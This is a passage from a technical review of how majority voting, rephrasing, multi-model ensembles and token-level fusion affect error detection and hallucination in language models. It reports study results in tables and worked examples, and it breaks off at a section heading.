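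If the first probe gives an answer a doubt score of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.9, the final score at λ = 0.5 is 0.55. Tan and colleagues chose the λ that performed best on separate validation questions.

The method only averages two probe scores for a finished answer, so it is not hidden-state fusion, although it is described as fusing hidden-state evidence. It can flag an error, but another step must withhold or correct the answer.

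The verifier was Qwen2.5 14B, or Llama 3.1 70B when Qwen2.5 14B had written the answers. AUROC on self-consistent errors rose for all four models on both question sets. The average gain was 0.06 for probes trained on the same question set and 0.08 for those trained on the other. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87, still below the 0.92 its own probe reached on inconsistent errors.

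Tan and colleagues also compared verifiers for Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, where the model's own probe scored 0.825:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | λ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The small verifiers were slightly worse than the model's own probe, yet adding them helped, so the two probes must have made partly different mistakes. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, which ignores the first model's probe. Most of the gain from large verifiers therefore seems to come from their better probes. Anyone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model on every answer could also have it answer the questions, though reading a finished answer takes only one pass and uses less compute than writing a new one.

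The method relies on different models making different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure covers one pair of models, and Llama is five times as large, so it may simply answer more questions correctly. A low overlap is also a reason to replace some samples with answers from other models.

### Questions on which voting hurts

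Voting can also do harm when the samples disagree but the most common answer is wrong. In Bahuguna's test on GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 samples made Qwen2.5 7B less accurate on 56.6% of the questions, even though its average accuracy rose slightly. Voting made Llama 3 8B less accurate on 65.7% of the questions, while its average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%.

Ten invented questions show how both can be true. On four of them, the correct answer is modal, with a probability of 70%. On the other six, the correct answer has a probability of 15% and a wrong answer is modal. With very many samples, the results are:

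| Questions | Correct, one sample | Correct, majority vote | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four with a correct modal answer | 70% | 100% | +30 points |
| Six with a wrong modal answer | 15% | 0% | −15 points |
| All ten | 37% | 40% | +3 points |

Voting lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions, but it raises accuracy by twice as much on each of the other four, as the gain formula for short answers predicts. If the correct answer had a probability of 20% on the six harder questions, the gains and losses would cancel. Above 20%, voting would lower average accuracy.

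These six questions differ from those with self-consistent errors. If the correct answer never appears, every sample is wrong, so voting can't do worse than a single sample. Bahuguna's percentages therefore leave out the questions that a model never gets right.

A system could avoid the losses if it correctly predicted when voting would help. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high, because the same samples were used both to choose that number and to measure accuracy. Bahuguna estimates that the achievable improvement over one sample is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

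Agreement did not help to find these questions. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64. The rule did save about a third of the samples. One reason that it didn't improve accuracy is that high agreement was a poor guide to correctness:

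| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5 7B, correct | Llama 3 8B, correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Bahuguna also tried a rule based on token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The rule was to draw four samples and vote over 64 only if their average entropy was high. It also did no better than using voting for every question. Qwen's responses averaged about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average entropy mostly reflected how predictable the wording was. Leaving out the answer token changed the average from 0.2232 to 0.2237 nats.

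The study covers one benchmark and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, neither trained for long reasoning. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the Qwen results are more convincing. Bahuguna fixed the main predictions in advance and confirmed them on 151 questions, where voting hurt accuracy on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. On this subset, however, voting left Qwen's average accuracy unchanged at 31.8%.

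Bahuguna is the sole author. A 2026 workshop accepted the first version, which included the voting results and both rules. Reviewers did not see later additions, such as the measurements of answer-token margins. In the later versions, Bahuguna also withdraws the original explanation for why both rules failed and does not explain why agreement failed.

### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later supervised training, but they tested neither explanation.

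If common misconceptions were the main cause, models trained on similar text should often share the same errors. The evidence is mixed. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 items on which both of their models were consistently wrong, when about 45 would be expected if the models failed independently. Tan and colleagues found a 9.6% overlap, which suggests that most repeated errors are specific to one model. Both results can be true because an overlap can be well above chance and still be small. Faulty questions can also cause shared errors, since two models that know the right answer will both appear wrong if the answer key is mistaken.

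The evidence for a training bias is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed GPQA results from graduate students who each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On average, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89% of its samples, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1's majority votes were slightly less accurate (48% against 52%). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

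Ding notes that training a model on human preferences can cause this by concentrating probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. The students also didn't record the exact model versions. When Ding repeated the test with known versions on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, and both models scored 48%.

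Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran a better-controlled experiment on a different cause. Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out a long chain of reasoning first, using the same weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per question in each mode and computed the chance that two different wrong samples gave the same answer:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

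Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that gave the wrong answer a. If six wrong samples split into groups of three, two and one, C is (6 + 2 + 0) / 30, or 0.27. If all six agree, C is 1.

Reasoning made errors more uniform. It raised the average C in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The net effect on voting was small.

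The prompt can also cause repeated errors, since every sample uses the same one. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority votes fell from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions the size of the drop is uncertain. The most common answer kept the same content across all orderings on only 35% of questions, so some of the agreement was due to an option's position rather than its meaning. But using different prompts did not remove every confident error. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question, although each question had only two or three testers on average.

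False information in the prompt has a similar effect. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested a system that answers financial questions from retrieved documents. With correct documents, its five samples agreed 55% of the time. When the documents contained wrong numbers, agreement was 59% and accuracy fell to zero, because all the samples used the same false figure. Models can also misread a correct source in the same way each time. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three Gemini samples scored 77.4%, while a single ordinary call scored 78.5%. In some cases, at least two of the three samples counted the same person or object twice because it appeared in two shots.

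### Rephrasing the question

Rephrasing a question may reveal an error that depends on its wording. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered that 3691 is not a prime number. In two samples the model claimed that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, and in another by 7 and 19. When asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", it correctly answered yes.

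SAC3's question-level check works as follows:

1. The model writes ten rephrasings of the question, then checks that each has the same meaning as the original.
2. It answers each rephrasing once.
3. It compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The doubt score is the share of new pairs whose meaning differs.

The comparison includes the question because the same answer can mean opposite things for different questions. For example, answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" contradicts answering "no" to "Does 3691 have any factors other than 1 and itself?"

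The table shows AUROC for GPT-3.5, comparing this check with ten samples of the original question:

| Test | Ten samples, original wording | Ten rephrasings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| NQ Open | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The first two results probably overstate the benefit. Every number in the first test was prime, so the correct answer was always yes. The second test asked whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, and the correct answer was always no. The wrong answers were prewritten sentences stating the opposite. If rephrasing merely made the model more likely to answer yes about primes and no about senators, the detector would look almost perfect even if the model could not identify primes or senators' colleges. The gains of about 0.07 on HotpotQA and NQ Open are more realistic, because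 the questions varied and humans had checked the answers.

Most of the benefit came from the first few rephrasings, and the paper suggests that two to four are enough. Checking meaning requires more model calls. An extended version of SAC3 also asks a second model the questions.

SAC3 only detects doubtful answers, but rephrasing can also change the outcome of a vote. The method in *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) uses as many samples as ordinary voting but divides them among several paraphrases of a math problem, then takes a majority vote over all of them. Suppose the right answer has a 30% probability under the original wording, and 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% under four paraphrases. If there is only one wrong answer, a large vote on the original wording fails, but one spread evenly over the paraphrases succeeds because the right answer averages 60%. Paraphrases that make the problem harder could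 have the opposite effect. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) also gives more weight to answers that recur across more varied paraphrases.

On factual questions, a vote over paraphrases would probably correct few repeated errors. Experiments by Kim and colleagues showed that even when rewording can correct an error, usually only a few paraphrases produce the right answer. Those few may still be enough to signal a possible error.

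Models also often repeat the same wrong answer when a question is paraphrased. When GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently wrong across paraphrases, they gave the same wrong answer to all three versions of the question 68.5% of the time. This figure excludes errors with a consistency score below 0.8, so the share among all errors is lower.

Rephrasing a question can't correct a false figure in a document that every version relies on. When *FinVeriQA* checked answers against the same corrupted documents, 65% were still wrong and unflagged. Checking them against an independent source reduced this to 23%.

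## Voting across different models

Resampling a model can't expose an error it makes every time, but a different model may not make the same error. For example, Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. A vote across several models can therefore correct some errors that survive self-consistency. How many it corrects depends on how often the models fail on the same questions and whether weak models outvote a strong one.

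### Three models that are each right 70% of the time

When a question has two possible answers, a vote of three models is right if at least two of them are right. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is then right 78.4% of the time. If the models always fail on the same questions, it is right 70% of the time, no better than one model. Other patterns of errors can produce results outside this range. The table shows how many of 100 questions fall into each group:

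| Pattern of errors | All right | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Vote right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 34.3 | 44.1 | 18.9 | 2.7 | 78.4% |
| Always on the same questions | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% |
| Never on the same question | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always in pairs | 55 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 55% |

Adding models doesn't remove the errors they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the limit for equally accurate models. In its mathematical model, each language model has a score for every question, which depends partly on a factor common to all of them, and it errs when the score is too low. If each model has an error rate e and the scores of any two have a correlation ρ, the error rate of a very large vote approaches

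Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 70% of the time, the vote's accuracy approaches 85% at ρ = 0.25, 77% at ρ = 0.5 and 72% at ρ = 0.8.

### Pooling votes and entropy

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, extend self-consistency and semantic entropy to groups of models. Their method divides a budget of N samples equally among the models and groups answers with the same meaning. The share of a group C is

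P(C) = (1 / N) Σ_m Σ_j 1(r_mj is in C)

where r_mj is the j-th sample from model m. The system returns the answer with the largest share and computes the entropy of all the shares, as for semantic entropy. Here is an invented example with 13 samples from each of three models, which name the capital of Australia:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
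| B | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.54 |
| All three | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.89 |

Model A alone would answer Sydney with zero entropy, but the pooled vote returns Canberra. The pooled answers have higher entropy than any single model's, so a system with a strict entropy threshold would withhold this correct answer.

Pooling samples from several models can produce a different winner than giving each model one vote. If model A always answers Sydney, while B and C each answer Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, most of the pooled answers are Sydney, although two of the three models favor Canberra. A model that repeats the same error every time therefore has more influence on the pooled result than one whose answers vary.

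### When a group beats its best member

Till and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them open models with 6 to 141 billion parameters, on 11 sets of questions: GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, TruthfulQA and eight subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They used about 40 samples per question and compared each group of models with its best member, given the same total number of samples. They identified the best member from the test results themselves, which makes it a demanding baseline.

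They measured accuracy, AUROC and AURAC. For AURAC, the system withholds the answers with the highest entropy first, and the metric averages the accuracy of the remaining answers over all thresholds. The table shows how often groups beat their best member:

| Groups | Number | Accuracy | AUROC | AURAC | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong and similar in ability | 586 | 92% | 92% | 100% | +1.33% |
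| Strong | 1,580 | 95% | 81% | 100% | +1.43% |
| Similar in ability | 928 | 90% | 68% | 98% | +1.24% |
| Random | 1,000 | 66% | 8% | 59% | +0.22% |

Groups counted as "strong" if their models averaged at least 70% on a separate set of MMLU subjects, and as "similar" if the standard deviation of those scores was at most five points. The groups overlap heavily because they all draw on the same 15 models, so 92% of 586 groups is weaker evidence than the same share of independent tests would be.

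The changes in the last column are relative, so a gain of 1.33% over a best member with 70% accuracy is less than one percentage point. The strong and similar groups gained 3.7% over the median member, a more relevant comparison for users who don't know in advance which model is best.

Random groups of models were usually worse than their best member at detecting errors. Till and colleagues attribute this to weak models, which often disagree even when the pooled answer is right and so raise the entropy of the group's answers. Near-unanimous agreement was still a better sign of correctness in a typical random group than in a single model, so such a group can suit a system that answers only when agreement is very high, despite the group's lower AUROC.

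Mixing models can also cost less than sampling repeatedly from the best one, because cheaper models supply some of the samples. In one representative group, the mixture was more accurate and cheaper than its strongest member with the same number of samples. But it still needed many samples per question, and the study compared API prices, not the cost of hosting several models.

A vote can also suppress specialist knowledge. If only one model knows an obscure fact and several others share a misconception, the majority is wrong. Averages over 11 sets of questions can hide such cases.

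### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
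| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for these similarities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

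The random baseline assumes that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option. Two models with no common training could still pick the same misleading option, and errors in the answer key can also inflate the overlap. These explanations matter for building better models, but a wrong option that many models pick harms a vote regardless of why they pick it.

Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group "knows" the answer, because 15 random guessers would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

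*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares errors across repeated samples from one model with errors across different models, using rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. Random deviations between samples from one model were almost uncorrelated, as independent sampling implies. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values, so averaging across models leaves much of the error in place. Unlike Kim, Garg and colleagues, the paper found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

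Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k models have an average error correlation φ, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never give more than 1 / 0.391, or 2.6 effective votes. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so two real models wouldn't necessarily match the panel's accuracy.

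A panel of nine models voted on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main test of 1,000 items, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two related tests, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best member. All nine models agreed on 319 items in the main test, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

These items test sentence interpretation rather than factual recall, and the "correct" label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Some errors the models shared may therefore be defensible minority readings, and the effective number of votes could be higher for clear factual questions.

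### Different models compared with repeated samples

Some evidence also favors mixing models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across models to choose among 12 answers written by Qwen3-235B. This method beat a majority vote over the same 12 answers in all seven reasoning comparisons, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The tests measured reasoning accuracy, and the method had information from other models that the majority vote lacked.

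The error correlation between models matters mainly in comparison with the correlation between samples from one model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from the best model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. Combining three of these models beat combining three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average. On MATH-500, where the models shared more errors, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

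In the tests by Till and colleagues, strong models benefited most from voting across models, even though they share more errors. One possible reason is that repeated samples from a single model also become more alike as models improve, which leaves room for a second model to help. Till and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

In most groups, some models are better than others. Chen also tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.8 to much cheaper systems. On average, their majority vote scored 10 points below the best member on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 2 points below it on a mixture of easier tests. Two weak models can outvote a strong one even if their errors aren't closely correlated.

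### Questions that every model misses

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how accurate a larger group's vote will be. In the example with three models that are each right 70% of the time, suppose every pair is wrong together on exactly 9% of questions, as if their errors were independent. All three can still be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 9% of questions. The vote is right on 73% of questions if that share is 0%, and on 91% if it is 9%, because the pairs' shared errors then all fall on the same questions.

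A different limit applies to any method that must return one of the models' answers. If all the models are wrong on the same fraction β of questions, the method can't be right on more than 1 − β. Chen measured this fraction for 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. All of them missed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, so β was 5.2% and the limit was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

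Question format had a large effect. Chen compared results on 79 science questions from GPQA Diamond with and without their answer options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model missed the same 10 questions (12.7%). In a large group, at least one model will usually guess the right letter, but models rarely guess the right name or number.

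Most tests of multi-model voting use multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate how often at least one model in a group would answer an open question correctly. When every model misses a question, only abstention or outside information can prevent a false answer. Disagreement can still help show when to abstain, since 67 models may be wrong in many different ways.

### Learning how much each model should count

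If some models are better than others, or make more distinctive errors, a system can learn to weight the models unequally by using questions with known answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested this with 15 models that estimated probabilities for 254 yes-or-no forecasting questions from a prediction market. Some outcomes were known before the models' training ended, so the main test used 94 questions resolved later.

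Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---:|
| Simple average of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Both learned methods also beat every individual model. But always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and only logistic regression did better than that, by a small margin. Logistic regression also beat the simple average overall, but it gave a better forecast on only 46 of the 94 questions.

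The weights were more closely related to how independent a model's errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) than to how accurate it was (−0.08). Nine of the models received negative weights, so a higher estimate from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the method exploits differences in errors instead of simply finding the best models. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. The experiment also used forecasting questions whose answers nobody knew when the models were trained, so it didn't test hallucinations about established facts.

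Learned weights don't always help much. On Kohli's panels, weighting models by accuracy and estimating their individual error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have reached if the models' errors had been independent.

### Selecting an answer by accuracy and confidence

Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, replace voting with selection. Their method, UAF, first uses a tenth of the questions to score each model j:

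score_j = accuracy_j × AUROC_j

Here the AUROC rates the model's uncertainty about its own answers. UAF keeps the K models with the highest scores. For each new question, it returns the answer of the model k with the largest value of

accuracy_k × (1 − u_k)

where u_k is the model's uncertainty about that answer, between 0 and 1. If one model has an accuracy of 60% and an uncertainty of 0.7, its value is 0.18. Another with an accuracy of 50% and an uncertainty of 0.2 has a value of 0.40, so UAF returns the second model's answer. Agreement plays no part in the choice. A confident specialist can therefore prevail over several doubtful models, but so can a model that is confidently wrong.

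Dey and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity measures how improbable a model found its own words, and HaloScope is a detector that reads hidden states. The table shows accuracy:

| Test | Majority vote | UAF, perplexity | UAF, semantic entropy | UAF, HaloScope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 56.5% | 51.3% | 60.8% |
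| TriviaQA | 65.6% | 76.0% | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| FACTOR-news | 61.4% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 81.4% |

UAF always answers, and on TruthfulQA it lowered the rate of false answers from 58.3% with voting to 39.2% when it used HaloScope. Its advantage depended heavily on the uncertainty measure. With semantic entropy, UAF barely beat voting on TriviaQA.

Part of UAF's advantage may come from leaving out weak models, because the vote used all six while UAF used the best three to five. UAF's accuracy fell when it included more models. A vote restricted to the same selected models would show how much the confidence scores contribute. The computation UAF needs grows in proportion to the number of models, and semantic entropy also requires sampling each one repeatedly.

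### Weights that change with the question

In *RAL2M* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues adjust how much influence each language model has for each query. Their system is for services, such as banks, that may return only human-approved answers. It retrieves a stored question and answer, and several models vote yes or no on whether the pair resolves the user's query. If the system rejects the match, it returns a fallback such as "I don't know".

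The method combines the votes as follows:

1. A separate text encoder turns the query into an embedding.
2. Small neural networks use the embedding to estimate how competent each language model is on this query, and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. The system adjusts these estimates using the yes and no votes, then combines them into a probability that the stored answer fits.
4. It returns the stored answer if the probability exceeds 50%.

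The latent variables in Hong and colleagues' "latent ensemble" are statistical estimates of each model's competence, not hidden states from the language models. The models contribute only their votes, so the method is output-level ensembling.

In one example in the paper, two models with estimated competences of 0.2 and 0.3 vote yes, and a third with an estimated competence of 0.9 votes no. The third model's vote outweighs the other two, so the system estimates the probability of a match at about 15% and rejects the stored answer, which a majority vote would have accepted.

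Hong and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of mismatched pairs that the system accepts. This differs from the rate of false claims, since an accepted answer may be true but respond to another question. They added open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters one at a time in random order:

| Models | Majority vote, accuracy | Majority vote, mismatches accepted | Latent ensemble, accuracy | Latent ensemble, mismatches accepted |
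|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 58.6% | 42.0% | 65.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 | 48.4% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 41.8% | 69.1% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 60.2% | 49.2% | 70.9% | 13.9% |

Under majority voting, adding a third model more than doubled the share of mismatches accepted, and five models did worse than two. Hong and colleagues attribute the instability to disagreement among the models. The treatment of ties may also contribute, because if a tie counts as a rejection, two models must both say yes to accept a pair, but three models can accept it even when one says no. Results for a single random order also depend on which model came third.

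The latent ensemble had the advantage of almost 58,000 labeled training queries, while a majority vote needs none. With a tenth of that data, the ensemble's accuracy was 56.5%, below that of the five-model vote. With the full data, a simpler neural network that also weighted models by query, but did not account for dependence between them, accepted 32.5% of mismatches.

The published precision and F1 scores imply that the latent ensemble accepted about 56% of the correct matches, compared with about 73% for majority voting. Some of the reduction in bad matches therefore came from accepting fewer matches overall, including correct ones. A vote that required four of the five models to accept a match would have been a useful comparison.

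## Combining models through token probabilities and hidden states

A vote counts a model's answer in full even if the model gave another answer almost the same probability. Averaging token probabilities or fusing hidden states can use more of what each model computed, but these values often aren't directly comparable between models.

### Models with different vocabularies

*Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares the vocabularies of six open models. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B each have 32,000 tokens but share only 24,184. InternLM 20B has 103,168 tokens. All six models share about 18,000.

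One simple way to average predictions despite these differences is to replace each unmatched token with the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary, but this can create new errors. In one example, the models were asked which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. One model's most likely first token was "Sun" and the other's was "S", and both could have begun the correct answer, *Sunset Boulevard*. The software mapped "Sun" to "un", and the combined answer was "unmasked". In another case, "Mass" became "ass", and the models placed a museum in "assachusetts". On GSM8K, two models combined this way scored 18.5%, while the better one scored 53.9% alone.

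The method that Huang and colleagues propose, DeePEn, avoids matching tokens one by one. It describes each token by how similar it is to a set of reference tokens. Two models may store very different vectors for "Vienna", but in both of them, that vector should be closer to the one for "Austria" than to the one for "banana". DeePEn uses this regularity in four steps:

1. The software finds the tokens that all the vocabularies contain and uses them as reference tokens, or anchors.
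2. For each model i, it computes the cosine similarity between every token's vector and every anchor's vector. A softmax turns each token's similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1. These form one row of a matrix R_i.
3. At each step of generation, model i produces its next-token probabilities p_i, and the software computes r_i = p_i R_i. Each r_i has one number per anchor, so the software can average them.
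4. One model serves as the main model. The software searches for the probabilities over this model's vocabulary that its matrix would turn into the average. It starts from the main model's own prediction, adjusts it five times to reduce the mismatch, and picks the next token from the result.

Suppose there are two anchors and the main model is choosing between Canberra and Sydney. Canberra's row is (0.8, 0.2) and Sydney's is (0.3, 0.7). If the main model gives Canberra 40% and Sydney 60%, its vector r is 0.4 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.6 × (0.3, 0.7), or (0.5, 0.5). If a second model's vector is (0.7, 0.3), the average is (0.6, 0.4). The main model would produce this vector if it gave Canberra 60%, so the combined system writes Canberra where the main model alone would write Sydney.

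With thousands of anchors, DeePEn's search doesn't reach an exact match. Making more than a few adjustments reduced the mismatch further but eventually lowered accuracy. The best adjustment size also differed between tests, so DeePEn needs some questions with known answers for tuning, even though it trains no model.

Huang and colleagues combined the best two or best four of six models with 6 to 20 billion parameters. Where answers came from a fixed set or were numbers, they compared DeePEn with a majority vote of four models. On the two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the comparison method instead selected the answer whose spelling was most similar to the others. The table shows accuracy:

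| Test | Best single model | Vote or most similar answer, four models | DeePEn, two models | DeePEn, four models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 74.3% | 74.3% | 75.9% | 75.7% |
| Natural Questions | 28.7% | 30.3% | 30.2% | 31.6% |
| MMLU | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 75.8% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.2% | 76.8% | 78.9% | 77.2% |
| GSM8K | 53.9% | 63.2% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

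Assuming the models always answered, DeePEn with two models reduced wrong answers on TriviaQA from 25.7% to 24.1%. Voting did far better than DeePEn on GSM8K. One likely reason is that averaging makes all models continue the same text, so they produce one solution, while a vote compares four separate solutions. DeePEn and voting together reached 65.3%.

On three of the tests, Huang and colleagues added models in order of accuracy, starting with the most accurate. Performance peaked at four or five models and then fell.

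### Discounting tokens on which models disagree

Averaging can also do worse than the best model alone. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* links many of these failures to badly matched tokens, and proposes a correction called CORE, which can be added to several matching methods. A matching method first translates the other models' predictions into the main model's vocabulary. CORE then works as follows:

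1. It computes the plain average p* of all predictions.
2. For each assistant model i and each token v, it measures the distance from the average, δ_i(v) = |p_i(v) − p*(v)|.
3. It multiplies the assistant's probability for that token by exp(−δ_i(v) / 0.5), which is 1 if there is no distance and falls as the distance grows.
4. It weights each model by the sum of these factors over the vocabulary, divided by the entropy of the model's prediction. Confident predictions have low entropy and so receive more weight.

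In the fourth step, agreement hardly matters if the sum covers a full vocabulary, as the formula specifies. Almost every token has a probability near zero in all models, so its factor is near 1. With 32,000 tokens, the sum always lies between 31,996 and 32,000, so the weights depend almost entirely on the entropy. Agreement still matters in the third step.

CORE discounts only the assistants, because only their tokens go through translation. A strong disagreement therefore favors the main model, even if the assistant is right. Suppose the main model gives Sydney 90% and Canberra 10%, while an assistant gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 5%. A plain average gives Canberra 52.5%. CORE gives the assistant 62% of the weight because the assistant is more confident, but then multiplies its probabilities by 0.43, so Sydney wins with 55%.

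The following results use UniTE, a method that matches a token to its opening piece in the main model's vocabulary. The models were the best two or three of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Best single model | Two models, plain | Two models, CORE | Three models, plain | Three models, CORE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 72.1% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 64.9% | 73.6% |
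| Natural Questions | 28.9% | 28.2% | 30.4% | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| GSM8K | 82.7% | 81.3% | 82.7% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| MMLU | 71.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 69.6% | 69.9% |

With three models on TriviaQA, CORE raised accuracy by 8.7 points, but 7.2 of those points only recovered accuracy lost through plain averaging. On MMLU, the combination scored below the best single model even with CORE. CORE added only about 0.1 points on average to DeePEn, which already avoids many matching errors.

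To test the effect of matching errors directly, the researchers altered up to 20% of the rows in the table that matches tokens. Plain averaging lost an average of 4.25 points, while CORE lost 0.38.

Some of the measured gains reflect wording more than truth. One question asked what the adrenal gland produces that the sympathetic nervous system needs, and the expected answer was "epinephrine". One model answered "adrenaline", another name for the same hormone, but the test counted it as wrong. Plain averaging produced "epineph r", with a stray space from a mismatched token, and CORE removed the space.

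Adaptive token ensemble decoding, published in October 2025, has the advantage of being tested for hallucination. It is designed for vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. The evidence for a description is in the image, so fewer errors about images wouldn't show that averaging can correct false facts learned in training.

### Picking one model at random

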